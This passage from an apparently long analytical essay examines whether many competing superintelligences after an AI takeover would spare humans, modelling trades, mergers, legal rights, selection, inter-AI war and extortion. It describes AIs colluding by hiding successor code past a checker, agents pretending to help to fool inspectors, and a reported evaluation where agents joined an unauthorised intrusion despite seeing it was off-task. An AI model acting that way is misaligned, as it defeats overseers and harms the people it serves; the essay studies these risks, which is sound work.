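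Greenblatt replied that these examples describe a slight preference, whereas he means a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. An AI that cares in his sense would still give up that share after learning how rich it was. An AI with a slight preference would trade a fixed amount of value for human survival, so the share it would give up would fall as it grew richer.

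The difference depends on how an AI's satisfaction grows with its resources. Let *R* be the number of galaxies it can use and *c* the cost of sparing. If returns are linear, so that each galaxy is worth as much as the last, and human survival is worth *v* galaxies, the AI spares people when:

*v* > *cR*

If sparing humanity takes a billionth of the resources an AI can reach, an AI that can reach four billion galaxies would let people live only if it valued their survival at more than four galaxies. An AI that valued it at one galaxy would not spare them in that case, but it would if it could reach only a hundred million galaxies, because sparing them would then take a tenth of a galaxy.

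Now suppose that returns diminish, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. The AI's satisfaction is then ln *R*, plus a bonus *h* if people survive, and it spares them when:

*h* > −ln(1 − *c*) ≈ *c*

*R* cancels out, so a bonus of a hundred-millionth outweighs a loss of a billionth however many galaxies the AI can reach.

Greenblatt says he is not assuming diminishing returns, since an AI could also leave people alone because it respects what they want. He accepts that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare people for that reason, but says humans often have other motives. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

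His critics doubt that AIs would resemble humans in this way. The commenter with the peaches thought that giving each concern its own share described some human behaviour well, along with minds whose parts bargain like members of a parliament, but was a poor fit for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. Another commenter argued that a superintelligence would be unlikely to ignore the absolute size of a sacrifice, because doing so would cripple its other abilities. That seems too strong, since an AI could refuse to take one inhabited planet and still judge quantities well everywhere else.

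Humanity might also have to share the AI's resources with too many other concerns. If an AI set aside 1 per cent of its resources for ten billion minor concerns, each would get a trillionth of the total, which might be enough for uploads but not for living people. If the AI's choices are partly random, preserving the Earth becomes less likely the more decisions it requires. If the AI chose this less favoured option one time in a thousand, and preservation required ten separate decisions, each made afresh, the chance would fall to one in 10³⁰.

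The diversity argument can still work if many AIs think about people the way the shopper thinks about apples, provided that one does not. That AI must then persuade, compensate or outlast the others.

### What an interested system could pay

Suppose that sparing humanity costs a billionth of everything, that the systems agree on who owns what, and that the interested system will give up at most a hundred-thousandth of its holdings to save people. Ignoring the tiny part of the loss that falls on the interested system itself, its position depends on its wealth:

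| Share of all resources it holds | Share of its own holdings needed to cover the cost | Most it will pay, in billionths of everything | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | One ten-millionth | 100 | A deal at any price from 1 to 100 |
| 0.01 per cent | One hundred-thousandth | 1 | A deal at a price of exactly 1 |
| One millionth | One thousandth | 0.01 | No deal |

The richest of these systems could strike a deal at any payment between one and a hundred billionths of all resources, since both it and the others would gain. The poorest would pay at most 0.01 billionths. To reach a deal, it would have to care about humanity a hundred times as much, enough to give up a thousandth of what it owns. Its limit, which equals ten trillionths, would still cover Greenblatt's cheapest option, so people might end up as uploads if only a poor system cared about them. A system that held less than a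 billionth of all resources could not pay to keep people physically alive even if it gave up everything it had.

A system that wanted humanity spared could offer other systems distant galaxies in exchange. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) discuss how groups with different moral views could trade in the far future. They compare this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but can acquire most of the coins, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, one group may care about our own solar system while others don't mind where their resources are. Groups may also differ in their patience or their attitude to risk. In one of the essay's examples, people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into a pleasant place to live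 and those who want the greatest total wellbeing take all the other galaxies, so both groups get nearly everything they want.

A deal can also be much better than a fight for both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that value systems usually do better by compromising than by letting the winner take all, unless they are complete opposites. Suppose the interested system holds 1 per cent of the power and cares only about human survival. If it fights the other systems with a 1 per cent chance of winning, humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. If it gives up its claim to everything but the Earth, humanity survives for certain, and the other systems get all but a billionth of the universe rather than a 99 per cent chance of getting all of it.

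This works because nobody else has a particular use for the Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that groups with similar concerns may gain less from trade than groups with very different ones. Two religions that care about worshipping different gods have little to offer each other, but either could trade with an environmentalist. A system that wanted to turn the Earth into a monument to its own origins would be worse for people than one that wanted only paperclips. If it held 10 per cent of everything and would spend a hundred-thousandth of that on the monument, it could bid 1,000 billionths of everything, ten times the limit of the richest buyer in the table.

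Impatient sellers would also demand more. If the other systems counted a month's delay as a loss of 0.4 per cent of everything, the buyer with 1 per cent would need to give up about 40 per cent of its holdings.

### Ways for the deal to fail

The coin collector relies on property law. Without it, he could pay one person for a coin and then discover that somebody else had taken it. The same could happen to a system that tried to buy the Earth before anyone had settled who owned it. The collector can also do without the few coins that museums refuse to sell, but a system trying to save humanity needs every indifferent system to agree or be stopped. Suppose 98 of the 99 indifferent systems accept payment and the last one does not. If that system can reach the Earth and nobody can stop it, the other 98 agreements won't protect humanity.

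Each of the other systems could hold out for more. The system with 1 per cent can offer up to 100 billionths, and the other 99 would lose only about one billionth between them. But if each of the 99 demanded two billionths, the total would be 198 billionths and the deal would fail, even though every system preferred a deal to no deal. Having more systems makes it more likely that one is interested in sparing humanity, but it also increases the number that could refuse.

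Ownership would solve much of this. If the systems had already divided the universe and the interested system owned the Earth, it would only need to keep what it had. The others would have to offer it something in exchange for permission to build anything that spoiled the climate. But the division might just as easily assign the Earth to the system with the most factories on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that the outcome of bargaining depends heavily on each party's power and on what happens if they don't agree. If the Earth will be consumed unless they reach a deal, the interested system is in a weak bargaining position, and delay helps the other side.

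Voting could be worse than a market for a small minority. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly but the majority doesn't especially value. Ninety-nine systems that would each gain a hundredth of a billionth from using the Earth would outvote the one system that would give up a hundred billionths to save it.

Even under a unanimous agreement, the buyer pays once, but the sellers have to leave the Earth alone for as long as people live there. Paying rent instead would help if the sellers were patient. Suppose a seller could gain 1 unit by seizing the Earth and receives 0.02 units a year for leaving it alone. If it discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, the rent is worth 0.02/0.01, or 2 units, so it keeps the agreement. If it discounts by 5 per cent, the rent is worth only 0.4 units, so it seizes the Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill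 expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible and would make negotiation very easy. Such contracts would remove the need for trust, and easier negotiation might remove some of the delay that makes holding out so dangerous.

An AI that loves people but runs on a single rented computer has no galaxies to trade and could not block an agreement by refusing to sign it. The search for "at least one" interested system should therefore count only systems that own property or can obstruct the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar threshold in their hopes about trade, which start from a minority with at least a millionth of the power.

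### Merging instead of trading

Systems might avoid hold-outs and broken promises by merging into a single system. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. When companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts without knowing what the other side knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers serve the owners. Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue their goals jointly.

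The simplest form of merged utility function adds up the parties' goals, as in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017):

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ score outcomes by each party's goals, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each score counts. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a compromise that respects everyone's shared preferences must take this form. But as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out, his theorem doesn't determine the weights. The parties must bargain over them, and a strong party will usually demand a larger weight.

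A small weight can be enough to save everyone. Suppose the 99 indifferent systems have a combined weight of 0.99, and their score is the share of all resources they get to use. The interested system has a weight of 0.01. Its score runs from 0 to 1, and human survival adds *h* to it. Sparing people adds 0.01*h* to the total and subtracts about a billionth, so the merged system does it if *h* is more than about one ten-millionth. If the interested system's weight is only a millionth, *h* has to be more than about a thousandth. These are the same thresholds as in the trading example, but here a single system decides and no party can hold out.

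The merged system spares all eight billion people if the small weight *h* is even slightly above the threshold, and they all die if it is even slightly below.

An interested system could also end up with nothing if it bargains only for a weight in the merged system's goals. Suppose it gets a weight of 1 per cent, its score rises linearly with the number of galaxies full of happy humans, and the others' score rises linearly with the number of galaxies they use. A galaxy given to humans then adds only a ninety-ninth as much to the total as one given to the majority, so the merged system gives every galaxy to the majority, including the one that contains the Earth. With linear goals like these, the interested system should insist on a guaranteed share of the galaxies, or on the Earth specifically.

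Disagreements about facts cause another problem. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that if the parties have different beliefs, the best compromise doesn't keep the weights fixed. They shift over time towards the parties whose beliefs better predicted what the merged system goes on to observe. In effect, the parties have made a bet. Suppose the interested system starts with a weight of 1 per cent and gives a 20 per cent chance to something that the others think is 80 per cent likely. If it happens, the interested system's weight falls to about 0.25 per cent:

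(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.0025

After five such mistakes, the interested system's weight would be about one in a hundred thousand. If it were right the first time, its weight would rise to nearly 4 per cent. The weights change only when the parties' beliefs differ. So an AI that was fond of people but worse at forecasting could join a merger on fair terms and gradually lose its influence.

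Some friendly AIs might not be able to join a merger. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers an AI that is corrigible, meaning it lets humans shut it down or change how it works. It seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible, because people could then shut down or change a system that partly serves the other AI's goals. The AIs that developers have made safest might therefore have the least influence over what the others agree to.

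Yudkowsky's prediction that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with one another and leave humans out also relies on merging. In an example from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an AI that secretly wants staples designs tiny machines, and another that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs for danger. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let the designs through. To verify this commitment, the checker would need to reason about the designer's code, which a human could not do. Or the designer could hide in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between the two.

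In this example, the checker gets half the universe because it can block the designs. Humans who can't block anything or verify a promise would get no share. An interested system in the checker's place could ask for human survival as part of its half, and the designer would have little reason to refuse something that takes so few resources. But the systems might reach their agreement before any interested system has the power to block it.

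Nobody knows whether AIs will be able to merge like this. Today's models have no explicit utility function that anyone could add to another, and the ability to verify another mind's commitments may develop slowly. AIs that coordinate only somewhat better than humans would still need contracts, courts and some way to punish cheats.

### Law between unequal agents

Matthew Barnett thinks law could bind even agents with very different goals and abilities. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he proposes giving AI agents some legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, if they ask for them. An AI that wants paperclips and has roughly human abilities would risk being shut down if it stole, and it couldn't make paperclips while shut down. If it could own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips instead. He accepts that the threat of shutdown wouldn't deter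 an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he expects such goals to be rare.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue similarly in the Virginia Law Review that if AIs could hold property, make contracts and sue over harm done to them, they and humans could make many small, mutually beneficial deals. Peace would then be the better strategy for both, because a side that attacked would lose the value of future trade. This argument also depends on humans filling a niche, since they must have something that AIs want to buy.

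Barnett also relies on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties fight because bargaining breaks down, not merely because they want different things. Suppose two countries both want territory worth 100, the stronger has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and war costs each side 5. The stronger country can expect 85 from fighting and the weaker 5. Any settlement that gives the stronger country between 85 and 95 is therefore better for both than war.

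By the same arithmetic, humans facing a superintelligence would get very little. If they had a one in a thousand chance of winning and a war would do the AI almost no damage, the AI would never need to leave them more than 0.1 out of 100. Because war would be terrible for them, they would be better off surrendering everything than fighting. Fearon's reasoning shows that a peaceful settlement exists, but that settlement may not leave the weaker side enough to live on. A system with an interest in people and a 10 per cent chance of winning could demand far more, and use some of it to support them.

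A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that, whatever the law forbids, an AI will look for ways to deceive or outwit others when it wants something they don't want it to have. Barnett answered that humans also want different things, yet wars and crimes are exceptions, and that good institutions can give very different agents a reason to cooperate. The commenter replied that human society works partly because most people strongly want to fit in, and that AIs may have no such desire. An AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic might do it even with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Barnett's argument is strongest for AIs that other agents can still catch and punish, and he expects such AIs to arrive before ones that could take over the world.

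Law might last longer if AIs also needed it among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Dai quotes in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, compares people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees don't expect to have useful skills, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect property. Hanson hopes robots will use the same law to keep the peace with people as they use with one another. Dai replies that AIs that can merge won't need law among themselves, let alone one they share with people.

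An AI that expects newer models to overtake it has a reason to want a rule that protects the weak. But a merged utility function could give it the same protection without also protecting humans. A legal system that protects people early on may therefore not survive once AIs have a better way to protect themselves. It could still give a system that values humanity time to acquire property, and a recognised claim to the Earth, before the other systems settle their differences without law.

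### From a small motive to survival

Greenblatt gives numerical estimates of how a small motive could lead to human survival. He assumes that AIs whose goals seriously conflict with their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power, and he describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative.

He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The reasons it might not be enough are impatience, an industrial race in which AIs fail to coordinate, and a failure to act on such a tiny priority. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their other work, he notes, though AIs in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better. Multiplying the chances gives:

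0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70 per cent. There is also perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs have a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. Allowing for this reduces the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 per cent and raises the product to 72 per cent. A few AIs might not want rapid industrial growth. Greenblatt's final estimate is about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

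He then adds other ways people could die. An AI might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which he thinks adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction. The takeover itself might kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, and he puts the chance of extinction at around 25 per cent.

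The 85 per cent covers two different motives. An AI might care about people itself, or it might spare them because someone else, possibly far away, would offer it something in return. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people. He gave a 75 per cent chance that outsiders would make it worthwhile, assuming the AIs cared about such offers and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or about 84 per cent. But Greenblatt accepted that they are linked, since both depend on how common kindness is among minds. Another commenter put the chance of sufficient kindness at no more than about 25 per cent and favoured a much lower figure.

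Without the outside payers, Greenblatt's later figure gives 0.35 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. That is still a substantial chance, but less than half of his original 68 per cent.

His estimate treats the AIs largely as one party. With many systems, the chance that at least one cares may be higher, but that system also needs enough power and a deal that lasts. Suppose that variety raises the chance that some system cares from 35 to 60 per cent, that such a system has a 75 per cent chance of holding enough resources or power, and that a deal then has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of all three is 34 per cent, slightly below the 35 per cent chance that a single ruler would care.

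## Whether a small interest in humans would survive competition

One of the first superintelligences might value people, but its successors might not. Premise 6 of the diversity argument requires the interest in humans to last, and competition could gradually eliminate it even if no system decided to abandon humanity.

The reasoning comes from natural selection. Systems build successors with slightly different goals. The systems that gather energy, chips and factories fastest can build the most successors, which tend to inherit their traits. A system that uses some of its resources on people has less left for growth, so its descendants make up a smaller share of each new generation.

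The speed of the decline depends on the handicap. If spending on people makes a line's growth factor smaller by a fraction *c* in every generation, then after *n* generations its size relative to its rivals has changed by a factor of:

(1 − *c*)ⁿ

In the imaginary case of a hundred systems, the interested system might start with 1 per cent of all resources. Its descendants would then hold these shares:

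| Handicap per generation | Share after 50 generations | Share after 315 generations | Generations until the line halves relative to its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.99995% | 0.9997% | About 693,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.95% | 0.73% | 693 |
| 5 per cent | 0.08% | Less than a billionth of everything | 14 |

If sparing humans takes as many resources as the upper estimate, a line with a 5 per cent handicap eventually has too few to keep them alive, even if it uses everything it has. It would reach that point in about six years if a generation lasted a week. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a similar example. It assumes 50 AI generations in one human generation, and people who help all AIs equally, whether or not the AIs help them. Over one human generation, a type of AI that gives up 5 per cent of its growth to benefit humans shrinks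 to about 0.077 of its former size relative to selfish AIs.

Christiano's case for small amounts of kindness fits the top row of the table, where selection has almost no effect. But the same upkeep can be a severe handicap early in the contest and a tiny one later. If the hundred systems together controlled 80,000 gigawatts, the 800 gigawatts that human bodies need would be 1 per cent of the total but all of the interested system's supply. Once that supply had grown a millionfold, feeding everyone would take a millionth of it.

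*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that selection would be weak if AIs adapted slowly, were few in number or hardly competed. It argues that developers probably couldn't breed selfishness out, since other people could still build more selfish AIs that spread faster. Systems that design their own successors may have more control than this suggests. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that an AI with principles would make sure any more powerful system it built respected them. That would prevent accidental drift within one line of successors, but it wouldn't stop a line without those principles from outgrowing it.

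An AI's scruples can also weaken without any AI building a successor. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In written reasoning quoted in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), one agent called the intrusion clearly unethical and refused to join. Another recognised that the intrusion was outside the intended task but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

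### Competing now and caring later

In an online discussion in September 2024, one participant argued that a tiny amount of caring would save people only if some of the early systems had it and the systems learned to coordinate before many generations of selection had passed. The participant expected superintelligences to learn to coordinate eventually, because a wasteful race is bad for all of them, but didn't know how much selection would happen first.

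Greenblatt replied that selection need not remove caring systems. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a caring system can compete as hard as its rivals now and act on its values later. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) calls this idea the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from Christiano. For example, a utilitarian can compete with a paperclip maximiser by copying everything the maximiser does except its final use of the resources.

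Another participant objected that long-run plans are useless to a system that doesn't survive the short run, and that the short run may reward different traits. In early human societies, people gained power by leading a tribe, and the best ways to become leader were often not nice. But tribes held together because people had evolved to enjoy being nice to one another, without calculating what they would gain. Greenblatt answered that a system which understood this would take care of its short-term survival too, and that AIs can keep their values stable more easily than humans could.

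The participant who set the two conditions described patience and useful values as substitutes. A system can spread because it wants things that help it spread, or because it plans well enough to spread no matter what it wants. If early AIs plan as badly as humans do, selection will act mainly on their values, and a small concern for people could disappear before patient systems exist.

A system that wants people alive also gains less from waiting than one that wants paperclips, which can make its paperclips a million years later. The system that wants people alive has to keep them from starving in the first decade, when competition is fiercest and its resources are smallest. It could store their brains and try to revive them later, but many people wouldn't count that as survival. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail humans among the ways that good values could put a system at a disadvantage.

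Some rivals might have an advantage that a caring system couldn't copy. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which value only growth and the consumption of resources. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A system that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else wouldn't do this, and it couldn't negotiate an end to the race because the locust wants to race.

Greenblatt commented that such a race would probably destroy only a limited part of the future. He thinks it about 80 per cent likely that defence has the advantage in space, because attackers must travel so far and whoever arrives first can use a small share of its resources to protect the rest, though he notes that the most efficient structures may be easy targets. If he is right about defence, a system that secured the Earth early could keep it while faster-growing rivals took the rest of the universe.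 This would help people only if the system interested in them survived the contest on Earth, where attackers would not have to travel far.

Coordination between systems could remove a small interest in humans. Someone in the same discussion suggested that if systems never coordinate, a few may keep small leftover values that nobody bothers to delete and that selection is too weak to remove. Systems that agreed on common goals might delete those values, unless the system interested in humans had bargained to keep its own.

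### Rewarding systems that help people

Selection would favour caring about humans if it brought some advantage. Lo and Zhao find one when failures hit many copies of an AI at once, such as a fault in their shared computers. If the AIs depend on people to restore them, and people restore the helpful ones first, helping works like insurance. Making humanity richer doesn't by itself provide the same protection, because selfish AIs share the benefit.

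This is part of the niche argument because it depends on a service that humans provide. It fails if AIs learn to repair themselves or people can't tell which ones helped. Even when selection favours some help, it may not favour enough for humanity to survive. In one simulation, five shared failures during the first human generation slowed the AIs enough for the human population to keep growing. With the same starting conditions but only one failure, the AIs multiplied too quickly and the human population declined towards zero. Humans won this race within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs. The parameters are illustrative, so these results are not a forecast of humanity's chances.

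Punishing selfish AIs can also backfire. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. Real help is the best strategy when the penalty is 30 per cent of growth, but pretending is best when the penalty is 90 per cent, because inspectors sometimes penalise honest helpers by mistake and never penalise successful pretenders.

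Chassang asks whether AIs could keep one another helpful after humans have lost all control. He simulated 100 farms, each managed by a language model following its own written rules. Barley farms had to trade with hops farms to make beer. They could give the beer to humans or use it to expand. Each simulation lasted 100 rounds. In every round, farms that had invested more in expansion were more likely to take over farms that died, and the models revised their rules based on recent results.

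| Starting rules | Share of all beer that went to humans |
|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 14% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 22% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't enforce these rules | 27% |
| Enforce strictly only while sharing is common | 33% |

Sharing declined over time in all four cases. Under the first three sets of rules, humans received about 6 per cent of the beer in the last twenty rounds.

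A simplified version of Chassang's model explains why strict enforcement collapses. Let *u* be the proportion of selfish farms, and suppose that the others, the enforcers, give away half their beer and refuse to trade with selfish farms. Each farm can then trade only when it meets its own kind, so a selfish farm grows in proportion to *u* and an enforcer in proportion to (1 − *u*)/2. Selfish farms therefore grow faster once they exceed a third of the population. If only one system in a hundred had an interest in humans, it would be far below the two-thirds share that enforcers need, and its boycott would mostly hurt itself.

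The fourth set of rules works better because farms relax their demands when few others share. In the theoretical version, farms following these rules give humans nothing until those farms are a large enough majority. That could let a concern for people survive a bad period, but humans might die out before it ends. The method also works only if AIs can read one another's rules before they trade and production stays spread among many AIs.

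### When competition produces recognisable values

In his December 2025 talk, Millidge doubted that fierce competition destroys all values. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which helps rarer species survive (frequency-dependent selection). He also argued that human kindness, justice and friendship arose from competition, because groups that cooperated did better than individuals who fought.

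Variety among plankton doesn't show that an interest in humans would persist, since a rare trait survives this way only if being rare gives it an advantage. Millidge's argument about cooperation is more relevant, and he gave conditions under which it produces values that people would recognise:

| Condition | Why it encourages shared values | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One AI might be stronger than all the others together |
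| Gains from cooperation | Trade is better than fighting | AIs with single, fixed goals may have less to trade |
| A temptation to cheat | Many values exist to discourage it | AIs that read each other's minds might not need those values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats meet the same partners again | AIs may remember better than humans |
| Good communication | Large groups can reach agreements | AIs could communicate far better, or even merge |
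| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save effort | AIs might calculate whether to cheat each time |

He also suggested that AIs might join together into "super-minds", whose values would have to appeal to the minds that joined. A super-mind obsessed with paperclips would attract few members, while one with something like liberal values might attract many.

Humans clearly don't meet the condition of equal power. Several people replied that AIs could be honest, loyal and even affectionate toward each other without treating humans the same way, and one pointed to how humans have treated other animals. Another distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating because it is useful. People quickly drop habits they keep only because they are useful when circumstances change, as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive. An AI that was kind to humans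 only because kindness was useful to it would stop being kind when that changed.

Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans or resemble human values. He had proposed connecting human brains directly to the AI society so that people could take part in it, which might make them useful partners. But unless people were useful partners or some member cared about them, a society of cooperative AIs would have no more reason to protect them than a society of hostile ones.

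### War between systems

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In his comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that a side in a war may have to grow quickly or seize resources from people to win. A few days' delay can greatly change how two rivals divide resources, even though it makes no real difference to the total a society can eventually own.

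If both sides double their factories every week, for example, and one pauses for three days to protect people, its rival will have about 35 per cent more factories (a factor of 2^(3/7)). After a month's pause, the rival will have nearly twenty times as many. Under the simple assumptions used earlier for the expansion of the universe, society as a whole would lose only one part in 120 billion of its resources from a month's pause.

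A small interest in people can therefore be enough to save them in peacetime but not in war. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything and would give up a hundred-thousandth of its expected winnings to save humanity. It would accept a drop in its chance of winning to 49.9995 per cent, but no lower. If protecting people reduced that chance to 45 per cent, it would abandon them, even though it would have spared them after winning.

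*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that at least one AI is more likely to benefit from killing people on a huge scale, perhaps with a pandemic, if many rogue AIs exist. And even if only some of the AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the others fight them or reach an agreement.

Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Another commenter put the chance of several competing groups at 80 per cent at most, and expected such groups to unite against humans anyway. Colonial powers constantly fought one another but still conquered other peoples.

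### Many systems or one

Having more systems makes it more likely that at least one values people, but it also makes a destructive race between them more likely. A single dominant system would end the race, but humanity would then depend on whether that system happened to value people.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many AI systems to one in which a single AI defeats the rest. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI wins, humanity has about a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. But they warn that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war, and that a high enough risk of this would reverse their preference.

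The choice also depends on how independent the systems' goals are. The next table gives the chance that at least one system values people and no race among the systems kills everyone first. It assumes that a race among a hundred systems would kill everyone half the time, and it leaves out whether the system that values people could get what it wants afterwards.

| | One system | A hundred systems, no race | A hundred systems, with the risk of a race |
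|---|---|---|---|
| Independent goals, 1% chance each | 1% | 63% | 32% |
| Identical goals, 50% chance for all | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If the systems' goals are independent, one system is safer than a hundred only if the race between the hundred would kill everyone more than 98 per cent of the time. Any risk of a fatal race makes a hundred systems worse than one if they all have the same goals. If shared training makes AIs alike, people could face the dangers of many systems without the benefits of diversity.

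Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether several systems would survive at all. They assume that the first powerful AI attacks its rivals as soon as it can. Let *A* be the time it needs to prepare the attack, *L* the second AI's lag behind the first, and *D* the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first AI wins if:

*A* < *L* + *D*

If the second AI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, it is ready on day 18. If the first AI's attack takes 30 days, it finishes too late, and both systems survive. If the second AI is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, the second AI can't prepare in time. The time an AI needs to become powerful doesn't matter in this model because it is the same for both.

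There is a provisional case that a single winner is fairly likely. In computer security, an attacker may need only one flaw the defender has missed, which favours attack until defenders can find nearly all the flaws. In one illustration, someone who expects lags of months and attacks that take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more.

More developers working on powerful AI would shorten the lag, making it more likely that several systems survive. But a few days' delay matters most when systems are closely matched. People would be safer if the lag were short and defence were also quick, because a system that nobody could overpower could slow down for people's sake without risking its survival.

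As a middle course, many systems could keep their different goals but limit how they compete, such as by banning locusts or capping military growth. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need such limits, but he finds them frightening because they require a great deal of central control and could end in tyranny or stagnation. They also wouldn't automatically protect people, since systems indifferent to humans could end their arms race and still build over every farm on Earth. A system interested in humans would have to make human survival one of the rules while the others still needed its agreement.

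## Whether diversity would also produce systems that harm or exploit humans

A system can be interested in humanity and hostile to it. If each of a hundred independent systems has a 1 per cent chance of being friendly (wanting people to live well) and a 1 per cent chance of being hostile (wanting them to suffer or die), there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is friendly and the same chance that at least one is hostile. The chance that both kinds exist is about 40 per cent, and with a thousand systems it rises to more than 99.9 per cent.

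This symmetry objection to the diversity argument can apply even if hostility is rarer than friendliness. If one system in a hundred is friendly and one in a thousand is hostile, a group of a hundred systems has a 9.5 per cent chance of including a hostile one, and a group of a thousand has a 63 per cent chance. The ratio still matters, because it affects how much power the friendly systems are likely to have compared with the hostile ones.

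A system can also exploit people as captive workers, experimental subjects or hostages without being hostile to them. It only needs a use for them, so exploitative systems could be more common than hostile ones.

### How likely hostility is

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers active motives to kill people unlikely but possible. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it could end up with goals about them that are bad for them. He puts the chance that such motives cause many deaths at about 8 per cent. The figure is low partly because he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. But a fondness for those people is equally specific, so reflection could remove that too.

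The risk would be higher with many separate systems. If each of a hundred independent systems had an 8 per cent chance of such a motive, at least one would almost certainly have it.

A commenter asked Greenblatt why an AI that acts on its small motives would act on the ones people want. The commenter suggested it might instead kill everyone while remaking the Earth to be more beautiful or law-abiding, or to provide rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that an AI could destroy the Earth for such a purpose and still keep people alive using few resources.

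Training probably makes friendliness more common than hostility, but it could produce both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* suggests that language models learn personas, or bundles of traits that occur together in their training data, so reinforcing one trait can bring out the others. It cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which briefly tended to threaten its users, and models that turned malicious after training on merely unpopular aesthetic preferences. The Center would rather have a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people than one that is spiteful or sadistic.

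These cases show that hostile behaviour can arise in current models, but not that it would persist in a superintelligence. If it did, it might appear in a whole lineage of systems at once, which would give hostile systems much more power than a single one would have.

Hostility can also be useful. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible and can earn respect, as it does in the mafia. But the essay predicts that the threatener's reputation would suffer in most cases, which would limit how far competition favours cruelty.

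In an online discussion of whether AI should be obedient or moral, one participant argued that large inequalities of power lead to domination as well as charity. The participant said that the powerful currently need other people as workers and soldiers, but once they don't, some of the powerless might live in pleasant zones paid for by charity, while others would live in zones run by someone cruel. Another participant pointed out that modern states keep many people alive without needing them, including prisoners and people on welfare. Both were arguing from human behaviour, so the concern about domination applies to AIs only if they have something like the human urge to dominate. An AI that learned charity from human writing could have learned that urge from it too.

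### People as hostages

A system doesn't need to hate people to gain from threatening them. Suppose a friendly system would pay up to a hundred-thousandth of all resources, or 10,000 billionths, to keep people safe. An indifferent system demands 5,000 billionths and threatens to kill everyone if it doesn't get them. Carrying out the threat would use up 10 billionths. If *g* is the probability that the friendly system pays, the threatener's expected profit in billionths is:

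5,000*g* − 10(1 − *g*)

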